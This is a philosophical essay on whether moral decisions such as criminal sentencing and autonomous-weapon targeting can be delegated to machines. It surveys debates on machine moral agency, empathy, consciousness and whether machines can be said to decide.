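# Can moral agency be delegated to machines? Empathy, interpersonal reasons and the limits of automated judgment

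## The question, two central cases and the basic terms

Whether people may delegate moral decisions to machines is a question in moral philosophy and the philosophy of law. It concerns decisions that can ruin or end a life, such as how long a convicted person spends in prison or which soldier an army kills. Many objections are about mistakes the machine might make, such as misreading the evidence, discriminating, or firing at the wrong person. But some philosophers and lawyers think a machine should not make such decisions even if it would make them more accurately than a person. They variously argue that a machine is not a moral agent, feels no empathy, cannot respond to a reason that nobody foresaw, or cannot respect the person whose fate it decides.

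Computers can already issue decisions of this kind. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) gives examples of what an automated system may output, from a restaurant recommendation to "bail is denied" and "target identified and engaged".

### A prison term and a target

Suppose a jury has convicted a man of armed robbery, and the law allows a prison term of three to twelve years. The court enters the case file and the pleas of both sides into a computer system. The system sets the term at seven years, and the man goes to prison without a judge reviewing the sentence.

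Suppose an army officer activates a weapon over a stretch of front where five enemy soldiers, all lawful targets, are moving between positions. The weapon can strike once, and it selects one of the five and kills him. This is an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. The officer knew that a soldier would probably die, but not which one.

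We assume for the sake of argument that, in both cases, the machine errs less often than the human who would otherwise decide. The sentencing system produces fewer terms that are too harsh or too lenient, and the weapon hits fewer civilians and fewer soldiers who are trying to surrender. This assumption doesn't describe any existing product, but it means that any remaining objection must rest on something other than accuracy.

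Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, similarly conceded in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers might sometimes reach correct judicial decisions, but said they would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, quoted the passage and replied that nobody had shown those bases to be unacceptable, and that only experience could settle how well a computer decides. Moor would always keep only one decision from computers, the choice of our basic goals and values.

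The stipulation that the machine "errs less often" is hard to make sense of in court. Moor distinguished decisions under clear standards, such as which horse to back, from decisions under fuzzy standards, where people cannot easily sort the results into correct and incorrect. A bettor who keeps picking winners needs no justification, but a professor who grades essays does, because there is no list of right grades to check against. A prison term is more like a grade than a bet, so for the sentencing system the stipulation has to include that its written justifications are at least as good as a competent judge's. For the weapon, there may be no correct choice among five lawful targets, and then a low error rate does not explain why it killed one man rather than the man beside him.

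If the machines are assumed to be more accurate than people, there is a strong moral case for delegation. Suppose human judges get one sentence in ten badly wrong and the system gets one in twenty wrong. Among ten thousand defendants, keeping the human judges means five hundred more people with the wrong sentence, some of whom will spend undeserved years in prison. Prejudice, fatigue and anger sway human judges and soldiers. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, reports the argument that machines are free of such impulses and of self-interest, and that they can decide in fractions of a second, which matters in war. A single system can also treat like cases alike, whereas two judges may give different terms to robbers with the same record. Misselhorn objects that this picture idealises AI and overlooks the biases that algorithms can have. This is a fair point about real systems,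 but the assumption of greater accuracy sets it aside. Moor thought that if computers saved lives and reduced suffering by making certain medical decisions far better than people, there would be a powerful moral argument for letting them decide, even against the wishes of people who wanted to decide for themselves. Anyone who opposes delegation in the two cases has to explain what would justify the additional wrong sentences and civilian deaths.

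### Agents, patients and persons

An avalanche can bury a skier, a dog can bite a postman, and an infant can poke his sister in the eye. An adult who did any of these things on purpose would have done wrong, and the victim could demand an apology or compensation. Nobody can sensibly demand either from the avalanche, the dog or the infant, because none of them is a moral agent. A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for what it does.

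They fall short in different ways. The avalanche does not act at all. Himma points out in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* that dogs do act, whereas a tree merely grows leaves. But a dog cannot deliberate about reasons, and an infant cannot yet do so. Philosophers disagree about exactly what a moral agent needs, but a common answer, which Himma gives, is free choice together with knowledge of right and wrong. Our reactions offer a rough test. Alrawashdeh (2023) observes in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* that resentment can be appropriate towards a person who punches me but not towards a cat that bites me.

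A moral patient is a being that others can wrong and whose treatment matters for its own sake. Someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog, whatever the owner thinks. Someone who sets off an avalanche on an empty mountain does not wrong the snow or anyone else. The dog and the infant are moral patients but not moral agents, the robber and the soldier are both, and the avalanche is neither. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, Semler (2025) sees no obvious reason to rule out a moral agent that is not a moral patient, and a machine might turn out to be one.

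In the debate about delegation, it is useful to define a "person" as a being that is a moral agent and to whom others owe the respect due to one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, philosophers often use "moral person" more broadly, for every being with the highest moral status, and common sense gives that status to infants too. The narrower definition picks out the standing that the robber and the soldier have as people who can give and ask for reasons, and it does not imply that infants have a lower moral status. Whether a machine could have this standing is in dispute. *Artificial Persons* (2026) ties personhood to the ability to reason and act morally instead of to sentience, the capacity for experience. This leaves room for machine persons, though the paper does not claim that any exist today.

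### Reasons that weigh and objections that stay

A moral reason is a consideration that counts for or against an act because of what is right, good or owed to someone. The robber's use of a gun to threaten a cashier is a moral reason for a longer prison term, and his decision to turn himself in may be one for a shorter term. The availability of a prison cell until March is an administrative reason rather than a moral one. Some philosophers use the term "moral reason" for a state of mind. Misselhorn, following a tradition that goes back to David Hume, describes a moral reason as a moral attitude plus a belief, for instance the judgment that it is good to maximise pleasure together with the belief that a donation would do so. The two uses are broadly compatible, since the state of mind is what moves an agent who responds to the consideration.

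Most moral reasons are pro tanto, meaning that they have real weight but other reasons may outweigh them. Suppose I promised to meet you for lunch, and on the way I find someone bleeding in the road. I should stop and help, but the promise still counts, which is why I owe you an explanation. Even very strong reasons can be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes the presumption against killing or harming a being of the highest moral status as extremely strong, but allows that it might be outweighed when the lives of a very large number of others are at stake, though there would still be reason for regret.

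A deontological objection to an act holds even if the act has the best results. The usual example is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think the killing would be wrong even though it would save more lives. An objection to machine sentencing that still holds under the stipulation about accuracy must either be deontological or point to a bad result other than wrong sentences, such as judges losing their skill at judging.

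Deontological objections can be pro tanto, meaning that they count against an act but can be outweighed, and people on both sides overlook this. Someone can think there is something wrong with letting a machine choose whom to kill, however well it chooses, and still think the army should use the machine if it would spare enough civilians.

### The argument against delegation

With these terms, the case against delegation fits into three premises and a conclusion.

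1. Only a moral agent may decide how to treat a person in matters of great moral weight.
2. The machine is not a moral agent.
3. When people delegate the decision to the machine, the machine is the one that decides.
4. So it is wrong to delegate such decisions to the machine.

If the machine is not a moral agent, it has no duties, so it cannot do wrong by deciding. Premise 1 must therefore be a rule that forbids people to assign these decisions to anything but a moral agent. The conclusion is then that people do wrong when they assign them to the machine. If the rule is only pro tanto, so is the conclusion.

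The phrase "great moral weight" is included because nobody objects to every kind of delegation. Semler holds that handing moral decisions to AI systems can be wrong even when the systems are accurate, but limits this claim to high-stakes decisions. Semler sees nothing wrong with an automated calendar, though deciding whom to meet first can be a moral matter. Alrawashdeh instead distinguishes "original" decisions, such as what the law should be, from "derivative" ones, which apply rules that others have laid down. In Alrawashdeh's view, only moral agents should make original decisions, while computers might make derivative ones if a person is willing to take responsibility. Alrawashdeh counts judges' decisions as derivative, so this version of the argument might permit the sentencing system. But Alrawashdeh also grants that the line is blurry, and a judge with nine years of discretion decides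 something that the legislature left open.

Few of these writers dispute premise 2 for existing machines. Semler thinks that an artificial moral agent is possible in principle but that no existing system qualifies. Alrawashdeh thinks that no computer could qualify unless it were conscious and had emotions. The philosopher Martin Peterson, in Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025), also denies that AI can be a moral agent by itself, and the article calls it a tool. That description makes premise 3 harder to defend. If the machine is a mere tool, like a calculator or a rifle, then perhaps the court sentenced the robber and the officer killed the soldier, and the machine decided nothing. Moor resisted this move by arguing that voters use a president to make decisions, yet the president still makes them. The argument works only if a machine can be enough of an agent to make a decision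 without being enough of one to be permitted to make it.

### Why a moral agent?

Premise 1 carries most of the moral load, and its defenders appeal to quite different things.

One defence starts from the claim that a grave decision should respond to every moral reason in the case, including those that no guideline mentions. Suppose the robber tells the court that he is the only person his brother, who has dementia, still recognises. A judge can see that this matters and shorten the sentence because of it. The system might also shorten the sentence, but on this view it would not do so because it recognised the brother's plight as a reason.

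Another defence starts from empathy, which means understanding another person's state of mind or feeling something of it oneself. On this view, nobody should sentence a man to seven years in prison without some sense of what those years will be like for him. In a related argument, Alrawashdeh claims that computers cannot be moral agents, because we know that killing is wrong partly by being conscious and understanding how grave it is to lose that.

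The defence from respect concerns the standing of the person affected by the decision. In Semler's example, Camilla, an executive, must dismiss one of two employees, and company policy lets her delegate the choice to her assistant manager or to an AI system. Semler stipulates that either would pick the right employee and supply the right justification, but still thinks it wrong to use the AI. Suppose that Fabiana loses her job and believes that the choice was a mistake. If the assistant manager made it, she can at least complain that he wronged her, but she has no such complaint against an AI system, just as a man knocked over by the wind has none against the wind.

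One objection is that Fabiana is better off if nobody can wrong her. Semler answers that if nobody could violate a right, nobody could respect it either, so the AI system trivialises her right to a fair decision. Another objection is that Camilla wronged Fabiana by using the system. Semler accepts that Camilla may be responsible for outsourcing the decision, but says Fabiana's grievance is about the dismissal itself. This answer is less convincing, because if Camilla dismissed Fabiana by means of the system, the dismissal was Camilla's act and Fabiana can complain to her about it. Semler's defence therefore still depends on premise 3.

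These defences can fail separately. A machine might notice unforeseen considerations, count them as reasons and revise its decisions accordingly, without having any experiences. Semler argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, so the idea is at least worth taking seriously. The defence from reasons would not exclude such a machine, but the defence from empathy would if empathy requires feeling. It would then also exclude a scrupulous human judge who feels nothing for anyone, and many people would want to keep that judge. A defendant who distrusts the local judges and asks for the machine is a problem for the defence from respect, since Semler allows that people may waive their claim to a decision by a moral agent, though the waiver does not help the machine recognise reasons.

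The stipulation about accuracy also affects each of them. Someone who wants judges to have empathy because empathetic judges pass better sentences has no remaining objection to a machine that passes even better ones. To keep the objection, they must hold that the court owes the robber a judge who can grasp what seven years in prison will mean to him, even if that judge would have imposed the same sentence.

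## What makes something a moral agent

One premise of the argument against delegation is that the machine is not a moral agent. Whether that is true depends on what moral agency requires. According to Brey (2014), philosophers usually require three things of a moral agent: it can act on moral reasons, it can answer for its acts, and others expect it to keep to moral standards. Some philosophers of technology require much less, and would count a spam filter that learns from its mistakes as a moral agent. Other philosophers require feelings as well, which would exclude any machine without them, however well it reasons.

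### Moor's four classes

Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorts machines by the part that ethics plays in what they do.

| Class | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions have good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them | A watch that helps its owner arrive on time |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built ethical considerations into it, usually safety or security | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
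| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies ethical information in varied situations and works out what to do, even when principles conflict | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgments and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something) | A normal adult human |

Some courts use a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. A score that helps to keep a man in jail is an ethical-impact agent. If its developers also adjusted the formula so that it doesn't overrate the risk for one ethnic group, the score is an implicit ethical agent too, because one system can belong to several of Moor's classes (Moor, 2007, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*). An autopilot is also an implicit ethical agent (Moor, 2006, *The nature, importance,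 and difficulty of machine ethics*). The autopilot keeps the plane at a safe height, but nothing in it represents the passengers' safety as a reason for doing so.

A language-model agent is harder to place. It uses a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to plan and carry out tasks, often with tools such as a web browser. Suppose a landlord asks one to draft an eviction notice for a tenant who is in hospital. It may point out that the tenant is ill, weigh this against the unpaid rent and suggest a payment plan, though nobody wrote a rule about tenants in hospital. That looks like an explicit ethical agent. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan accept that a neural network trained on ethical examples could be one if it adjusts to novel situations. They place explicit ethical agents on a range from narrow to general. A narrow one might be a self-driving car that, when it cannot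 avoid a crash, swerves into the lane with fewer pedestrians because that maximises happiness. A fully general one could handle moral problems of almost any kind. A language-model agent that will discuss evictions, organ transplants and sieges is closer to the general end.

Moor writes that explicit ethical agents act from ethics and not merely according to it, but the 2007 paper requires only that such an agent have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. An agent could meet this requirement without having principles, by acting as if it had them in every situation tested. Formosa and Ryan call a fully general explicit agent the functional equivalent of a full ethical agent. On Moor's definitions, only consciousness, intentionality and free will would then separate it from an adult human. Much of the dispute about machine moral agency is over whether these differences matter.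 Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, thinks they matter so much that the weaker "agents" are not agents at all.

### Agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend the least demanding view, which they call "mind-less morality". On this view, an agent must be interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Such an agent is a moral agent if it can do good or evil, whether or not it has free will, mental states or responsibility.

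Whether a thing has these properties depends on what the observer looks at, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. For example, a device can play noughts and crosses by drawing beads from matchboxes, with a rule for adding or removing beads after each game. Someone who watches only a long series of games will call the device adaptable because its play improves, but someone who also sees the beads will not, because it is following a fixed rule. Morality is then a threshold on whatever the observer measures. A spam filter might count as good if it wrongly blocks no more than one message in a thousand.

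Suppose a human and a machine care for hospital patients, and an observer sees only what each does. One kills a patient and the other cures one. If the observer cannot tell which is the human, it seems arbitrary to call only one of them a moral agent. A natural objection is that nobody would blame the machine. Floridi and Sanders reply that being the source of a good or bad act is different from being responsible for it. For example, a rescue dog that finds a buried climber is the source of something good, but nobody thinks the dog is morally responsible.

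This may help an engineer who needs to know which component to repair, but it does little to weaken the argument against delegation. People who say that only a moral agent may sentence a robber are using "moral agent" in a stricter sense that excludes rescue dogs, and they can accept that Floridi and Sanders use it more widely.

On the stricter account in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (Misselhorn, 2024), a functional moral agent must recognise the morally relevant aspects of a situation as such, process them and respond appropriately. Misselhorn places it between Immanuel Kant's merchant, who treats customers fairly because it is good for business, and Kant's person who acts out of duty. One example is a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help. It is more than a tool because its programmers do not choose its particular replies, just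 as the programmers of a chess computer do not choose its moves. But it lacks consciousness, intentionality, free will and the capacity for critical reflection, so it is not a full moral agent and bears no responsibility.

Misselhorn adds that a machine has even this lesser status only because people interpret it that way. If humanity died out while the chatbot kept running, it would cease to be a moral agent, since nobody would be left to read the pixels on its screen as an offer of help. The last human on Earth, by contrast, would still be a full moral agent. This argument is more convincing for a chatbot than for a system that acts on its own output. If a robot writes itself a note to water the greenhouse and acts on it the next day, no person needs to interpret the note. Misselhorn could reply that the note merely causes the watering and means nothing to the robot. But then the objection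 is that nothing means anything to the robot, which would apply whether or not people still existed.

### Véliz's moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a human being molecule for molecule and behaves like one, but has no experiences. It screams when it touches a hot stove, but feels nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It could give to charity or betray a friend, but it would never feel pity or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble zombies in the tasks where they replace people, and that neither can be a moral agent.

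1. A moral agent must be autonomous and accountable.
2. Autonomy and accountability both require moral understanding.
3. Moral understanding includes understanding what it is to inflict pain, and only a being that has experienced pain can understand that.
4. Algorithms experience nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz works through eight senses of "autonomous" that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguished. One of them, getting by without outside help, applies even to a tornado. Véliz keeps self-governance and responsiveness to reasons as requirements for moral agency. She also requires accountability, which means recognising other people's claims and being open to blame for ignoring them. Floridi and Sanders would not require this, but the argument against delegation relies on it, so requiring autonomy and accountability is fairly safe here. Véliz also warns that if people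 blame machines, the designers will escape blame. That is a reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it is not evidence about whether a machine is a moral agent. Designers need not escape blame either, since a gang boss who hires a killer is still blamed even though the killer is a moral agent.

Véliz argued in 2021 that autonomy and accountability require an understanding that machines lack, partly because algorithms were too inflexible to be persuaded by good reasons. A program that finds poor people and shows them advertisements for nearly worthless college degrees could not consider whether this was wrong and quit. This part of the argument is weaker now, because language-model agents do sometimes change course when a user gives them a reason, and sometimes refuse a task.

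Véliz also gives an argument that doesn't depend on how machines behave. Suppose a zombie is standing on your foot and steps off when you say it is hurting you. Véliz doubts that it is responding to your reason, because it has never felt pain and your pain does not matter to it. This argument draws on David Hume's view that belief alone never moves anyone to act morally without a passion. Véliz writes that for a machine that feels nothing, "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their weight. But philosophers now usually understand Hume's view as requiring a desire, which leaves open whether the desire has to be felt.

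The argument's central claim is that understanding pain takes experience of pain. If "pain" means physical pain, this is false. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. Imagine that one of them becomes a nurse. She doesn't know what a burn or a broken leg feels like, but she brings the morphine on time and is ashamed on the night she forgets. She is plainly a moral agent, and she understands what she did to the patient well enough to deserve the blame.

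A defender of Véliz can widen the requirement. Véliz already allows that someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, and that a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough. The nurse has grieved and been lonely, so she knows what it is for something to feel bad, and she can extend that to burns. She then still counts as a moral agent, but the defender has conceded that she understands burns by inference, from other experiences and from what patients tell her. The best reason to think this inference must start from a feeling is that grief and burns are both awful, and a being that has never felt anything awful has no such experience to infer from.

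Véliz also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate pain better tend to be more callous, and suggests that their insensitivity to pain may contribute to their callousness. The correlation can't show this, since a third factor might cause both. Psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, so if they are not moral agents, as Véliz thinks, the reason must be something other than a complete lack of feeling. Véliz accepts this, and claims only that sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, is necessary for moral agency, not sufficient.

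The remaining claim is that algorithms experience nothing. Véliz puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they do, and suspects that feeling may require a living body, with a heart that beats faster and skin that sweats. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats machine consciousness as an open question, partly because experience is by definition hard to observe from outside. If a machine turned out to feel, Véliz's argument would no longer exclude it from moral agency.

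### Semler on agency without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team of engineers and philosophers who can build any capacity into a robot except consciousness, and argues that they could still build a moral agent. Semler means phenomenal consciousness, which is broader than Véliz's sentience because it includes neutral experiences such as seeing a square. Semler grants that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning and memory, but a zombie has that too. Semler then takes four capacities that moral agency requires and argues that a being could have each without experiencing anything.

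The first is action. Drivers brake and steer without being aware of each movement, but they are still acting. On the standard theory, an act is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that none of these has to feel like anything. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but that belief doesn't feel like anything to her. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing.

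The marker is a weak example because the teacher wants it only as a means to the lesson, and wants the lesson for some further end. A defender of Véliz can say that this chain must end in something she cares about, where caring means being glad or sorry. Semler replies that a further desire, such as the wish to share her knowledge, need not feel like anything either. That may be true of the teacher, but she can be glad or sorry, so her example doesn't show that a being that never feels anything could want something for its own sake.

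A moral agent also needs moral concepts, which toddlers lack. Semler thinks having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately, in sophisticated ways and in new combinations. Someone can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any. Semler distinguishes the first-person concept of pain, which comes from feeling it, from the third-person concept, which we use when someone else is hurt. A robot with only the third-person concept would know how pain changes behaviour, that people want it to stop and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know what it ought to do.

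A defender of Véliz will ask how the robot knows that causing pain is bad. People try to avoid pain, but they also try to avoid parking tickets, and torturing someone is far worse than giving them a ticket because of how torture feels. The robot can learn from us that torture feels terrible, but it seems to be taking our word for the fact that makes torture wrong. Semler could answer that we often take each other's word too. A man who has never had a migraine believes his wife when she says hers are unbearable, and he does wrong if he turns up the music.

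Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing morally relevant features, counting them as reasons, and changing one's decision because of them. Suppose a man can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that will injure nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he must notice the bystander, count the likely injury as a reason against the short way, and take the longer way because of it. An agent that believes helping a stranger is right, and wants to do what is right, acts for a moral reason when it helps, whether or not it feels anything.

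Véliz argues that an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it can feel the reason's pull. Semler replies that this mistakes how people usually decide for how any agent must decide. People sometimes decide well when their feelings are evenly balanced or favor the wrong choice. If we learned that someone had made a series of careful moral decisions without being influenced by any feeling, we wouldn't conclude that she had ignored the reasons. This is a good reply to Véliz's claim, though it assumes that a desire doesn't have to be felt. Véliz also argues that morality is not a set of rules. A program told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and however many exceptions the programmers added, a new case would arise that the exceptions didn't cover. When other critics argue this way, Semler replies that the argument counts against one way of programming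 machines and has nothing to do with consciousness.

Moral understanding is the hardest of the four for Semler. Semler follows the philosopher Alison Hills in treating understanding why an act is wrong as a set of abilities, such as following someone's explanation, giving it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. None of these seems to need experience. Semler also argues that our own experience contributes less to our understanding than we suppose. A woman who has occasionally been sad does not thereby understand depression, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that she does. We can't imagine what it is like to be an octopus, but we understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. Semler cites the philosopher Lidal Dror, who holds that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than exactly how the hurt feels.

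Semler acknowledges that all the people in these examples are conscious. They lack a particular experience, whereas the robot lacks all experience, so someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness can say that these people rely on the little experience they have. Judging how bad a pain is poses another difficulty. Someone who has felt both mild and severe pain has some idea of what she is comparing when she judges that one patient is worse off than another. A being that has felt neither would have to learn the whole scale from other people's reports, much as a person born deaf might learn which concert halls have the better sound, though it might become very good at this. Semler admits that the case is partly speculative, because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, and settles for shifting the burden of proof to those who require consciousness. They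 must explain what knowledge about pain leaves out and why the missing part matters to moral agency.

Zombies can't settle this disagreement. A zombie can by definition do whatever a human can, so it is a moral agent if moral agency consists of abilities. Semler describes all four capacities as abilities, and someone who shares Véliz's intuition will say that the descriptions leave out what matters. Accountability is the best place to look for what is missing. Semler's zombie, having hurt someone, can explain why it was wrong and offer compensation. But it cannot feel remorse, and Véliz argues that locking up a being that feels and values nothing would not punish it. Semler grants that praise meant to please the agent would be out of place, and that the argument won't persuade those who, like P. F. Strawson, base responsibility on emotions. A zombie can therefore answer for a wrong if that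 means explaining it and making amends, but not if it means being sorry.

### The AI systems of late 2026

It is undisputed that current language-model agents can pick out morally relevant facts in an unfamiliar case, give reasons for a verdict, revise it when someone adds a fact, and argue for opposite verdicts on request. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can produce answers from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. It recommends studying what models produce separately from whether they are morally competent, because people who rate a model's moral judgments highly are rating the text.

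It is disputed whether models understand the moral text they produce. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes judging models by whether their outputs stay within the range of ethically defensible human responses, since nobody has direct access to their internal states. But it also holds that models only simulate moral behaviour without understanding it. These claims are in some tension, because if we can't see what is going on inside a model, we need some other ground for being sure that it doesn't understand.

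Keshet (2026) offers such a ground in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. A language model maps inputs to probabilities and then samples an output. Keshet argues that this randomness is not choice, that the model's words have meaning only because people give it to them, and that the model does not own its outputs as commitments. The point about probabilities proves little by itself, since a complete description of a judge's neurons wouldn't include reasons either. The point about commitment is stronger. A judge who would defend three years for the robber on Monday and nine on Tuesday, depending on who asked, has not committed herself to either.

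Floridi and Sanders would count a language-model agent that learns from its interactions as a moral agent, along with the spam filter. Misselhorn would count it as at most a functional moral agent that bears no responsibility. Both views are compatible with the premise that the machine is not a moral agent in the sense required by the argument against delegation. Véliz's view supports that premise for any machine that feels nothing, however capable it is.

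Semler's view makes the premise much less secure. Semler excludes cash machines and simple chatbots and expects real artificial moral agents to take a long time to develop. But current models at least appear to follow a moral explanation, rephrase it and apply it to a similar case. On this view, whether they are moral agents depends on whether they have these abilities or only produce text that suggests they do, and on whether they have lasting desires and commitments of their own. The answer could be different for later models. If the premise is to hold however good the models become, it needs Véliz's claim about experience or another requirement that no improvement in ability could meet. Otherwise, as Semler points out, opponents of robot judges may one day have to explain why a moral agent that feels nothing should not pass sentence.

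## Who decides when a machine decides

Even if Véliz is right that nothing without feelings can be a moral agent, the argument against delegation still needs its third premise, that the machine decides. If the officer and the court decide instead, nobody has broken the rule that only a moral agent may make such decisions.

### Tools and delegates

On the tool view, the person who launches the weapon or installs the system makes the decision, and the machine carries it out. On the delegate view, the person leaves the decision to the machine.

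Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends the tool view. Heller thinks that people who object to a weapon "deciding" whom to kill are treating it as if it were human. The weapon follows rules that people wrote before launch. For instance, it may be programmed to fire if a camera image matches a database image with a probability above 95 percent, and otherwise to keep searching. So when it kills, "a human has decided to kill". Heller cites the ethicist Deane-Peter Baker, who concludes that it is nonsense to say the operator delegated the decision if the weapon has not made it. The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, whom Heller also quotes, take the delegate view. They say that the whole purpose of such a weapon is to decide who lives or dies, as a soldier would in its place.

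Much of this disagreement is about the word "decide". If deciding requires free will or an understanding of death, existing weapons decide nothing and the third premise is false. But the delegate view needs only a thinner sense of the word, in which to decide is to settle an open question by responding to features of the case. Suppose a factory owner sets a guard dog on five burglars, and the dog bites the one who runs. The owner decided that the dog would bite somebody, and the dog decided whom. The dog is not a moral agent, and if the bite was wrongful, the owner is to blame. So a person can be clearly responsible for an outcome without having made every decision that led to it.

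The thin sense also helps us tell a tool from a delegate by how much the person's own choice leaves open. If the law fixed five years for armed robbery and two more for using a gun, a system that added them up would be a calculator, and the legislature would have decided on the seven years. If the law allows three to twelve years and the system has learned from old cases how much a guilty plea should count, no person chose that weight, and nobody can say before the hearing whether the robber will get four years or ten. Many cases fall in between, but the second system is close to being a delegate.

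Heller also quotes the lawyer Tim McFarland, who holds that a machine remains an instrument of its developers' will whether or not they could have foreseen what it does. This seems too strong. A recruit can act on his training in ways his drill sergeant did not foresee, and we don't say the sergeant decided whom the recruit shot. McFarland could answer that the recruit, unlike the machine, has a will of his own. That may be true, and it is a reason to deny that the machine is a moral agent, as opponents of delegation already do, but it doesn't show that the developers settled a question they had never considered.

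### Choosing a class and choosing a man

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, separates two choices that the dispute tends to treat as one. A programmer called Tam makes the macro-choice by setting a weapon to find and kill enemy combatants. The weapon may then attack one combatant rather than either of two others, and it may be impossible to find out why. Leveringhaus grants that there is some merit to the claim that the machine makes this micro-choice.

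Heller concedes that nobody can know in advance every target an autonomous weapon will engage. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which Heller criticises, thinks this is a moral problem. The user knows only that the weapon will attack, say, armoured vehicles with a certain technical signature, somewhere in a given area within the next few hours, and so doesn't form an intention about each attack.

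Heller replies that militaries have long fought this way without ethical objection. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. The CAPTOR mine of the Cold War detected Soviet submarines by sound and fired at whichever came near. In barrage fire, gunners fill an area with shells, and in reconnaissance by fire, soldiers shoot at a suspected position to make the enemy reveal himself. The people who use these weapons and tactics don't pick out an individual target, yet we say that they decided to attack.

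Schwarz and Renic (2025), replying to Heller, deny that programming a weapon whose exact actions nobody can know is the same as making the decision to kill in the moment. They say critics are concerned that the machine takes over a role that used to rest on human judgment, and need not believe that it decides as a human does. They also reject torpedoes and soldiers who fire at a treeline as precedents. The weapons that worry them use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of parameters than a torpedo does. The soldier may not know whom he will hit, but he understands what it is to kill someone and can take responsibility for it.

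How much a person knew when he made his choice is more likely to matter than how much time passed before the killing. Time cannot matter in itself, because a man who posts a letter bomb has decided to kill even if he is asleep when it goes off. When the officer activates the weapon, the five soldiers may still be in their dugout, and he cannot have judged whether to kill a particular one of them because he knows nothing about that man. The crew of a helicopter that drops a homing torpedo may know just as little about the submarine's sailors, so Heller is right that this ignorance is not new. But the crew is less ignorant in one respect, because it drops the torpedo in response to a particular sonar contact, whereas someone who sends a drone to hunt combatants across a province for a week knows almost nothing about whom it will attack or in what circumstances.

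Schwarz and Renic's reply doesn't quite support the third premise, because they too deny that machines make decisions in the human sense. If the officer did not decide that this man should die, and the weapon cannot decide such things, then nobody decided it. An opponent of delegation could accept this and replace the third premise with a weaker one, that no moral agent decides how to treat this particular person. The complaint would then be that somebody should have decided and nobody did. The weaker premise avoids the dispute over whether machines can decide, but it assumes that a choice about a whole class of people is not a decision about each of them.

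Leveringhaus doubts that the micro-choice matters in war. Suppose an artillery operator fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions, killing one man and missing another. The only explanation for why this man died is that he was a combatant in the wrong place at the wrong time. Leveringhaus sees no reason to judge the weapon's micro-choice differently.

This is fairly convincing for the five soldiers. But unlike a mortar shell, the weapon selects its target, and it can do so on a bad basis. If it always struck the man with a limp because he was the slowest, somebody should have asked whether that was acceptable. That objection is to the targeting rules, though, and an engineer could meet it by making the weapon pick at random among the five.

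The analogy is much less helpful in court, where the macro-choice is the legislature's range of three to twelve years and the micro-choice is the seven-year sentence. In war the macro-choice matters more morally, because a man is targeted for being an enemy combatant. A conviction for armed robbery settles only that the robber's sentence should fall within the range. The details of his case, such as the gun, his surrender to the police and the brother who depends on him, bear on the micro-choice. A judge could not explain why he got seven years, rather than another term in the range, just by saying that he was a robber. So it is harder to deny that the machine decides something important in the sentencing case than in the weapon case.

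### Harm without a duty-bearer

A machine can gravely harm people without being a moral agent, just as an avalanche can, but it is harder to say whether the machine wrongs them. The philosopher Linda Eggert raises this question with a puzzle she calls Agency Without Duties. Normally, your right not to be harmed goes with my duty not to harm you, and I violate your right by breaching my duty. An autonomous system acts with some independence from people, but it has no duties. Suppose a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, although its designers, owner and regulator all did what they should. If violating a right means breaching a duty, and nobody breached one, it seems that nobody violated the pedestrian's right not to be killed.

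Eggert finds it inadequate to say that the pedestrian was just unlucky, like someone struck by lightning, because harming an innocent person should have moral consequences that a landslide doesn't have, such as a claim to compensation. The crash seems to fall somewhere between a case of negligent driving and a runaway trolley set in motion by the wind. But Eggert also allows that people can owe compensation for harm they are not morally responsible for, for instance because they caused it or benefited from it, which weakens her point about compensation. The pedestrian's family could therefore have a claim against the car's owner even if her death was bad luck.

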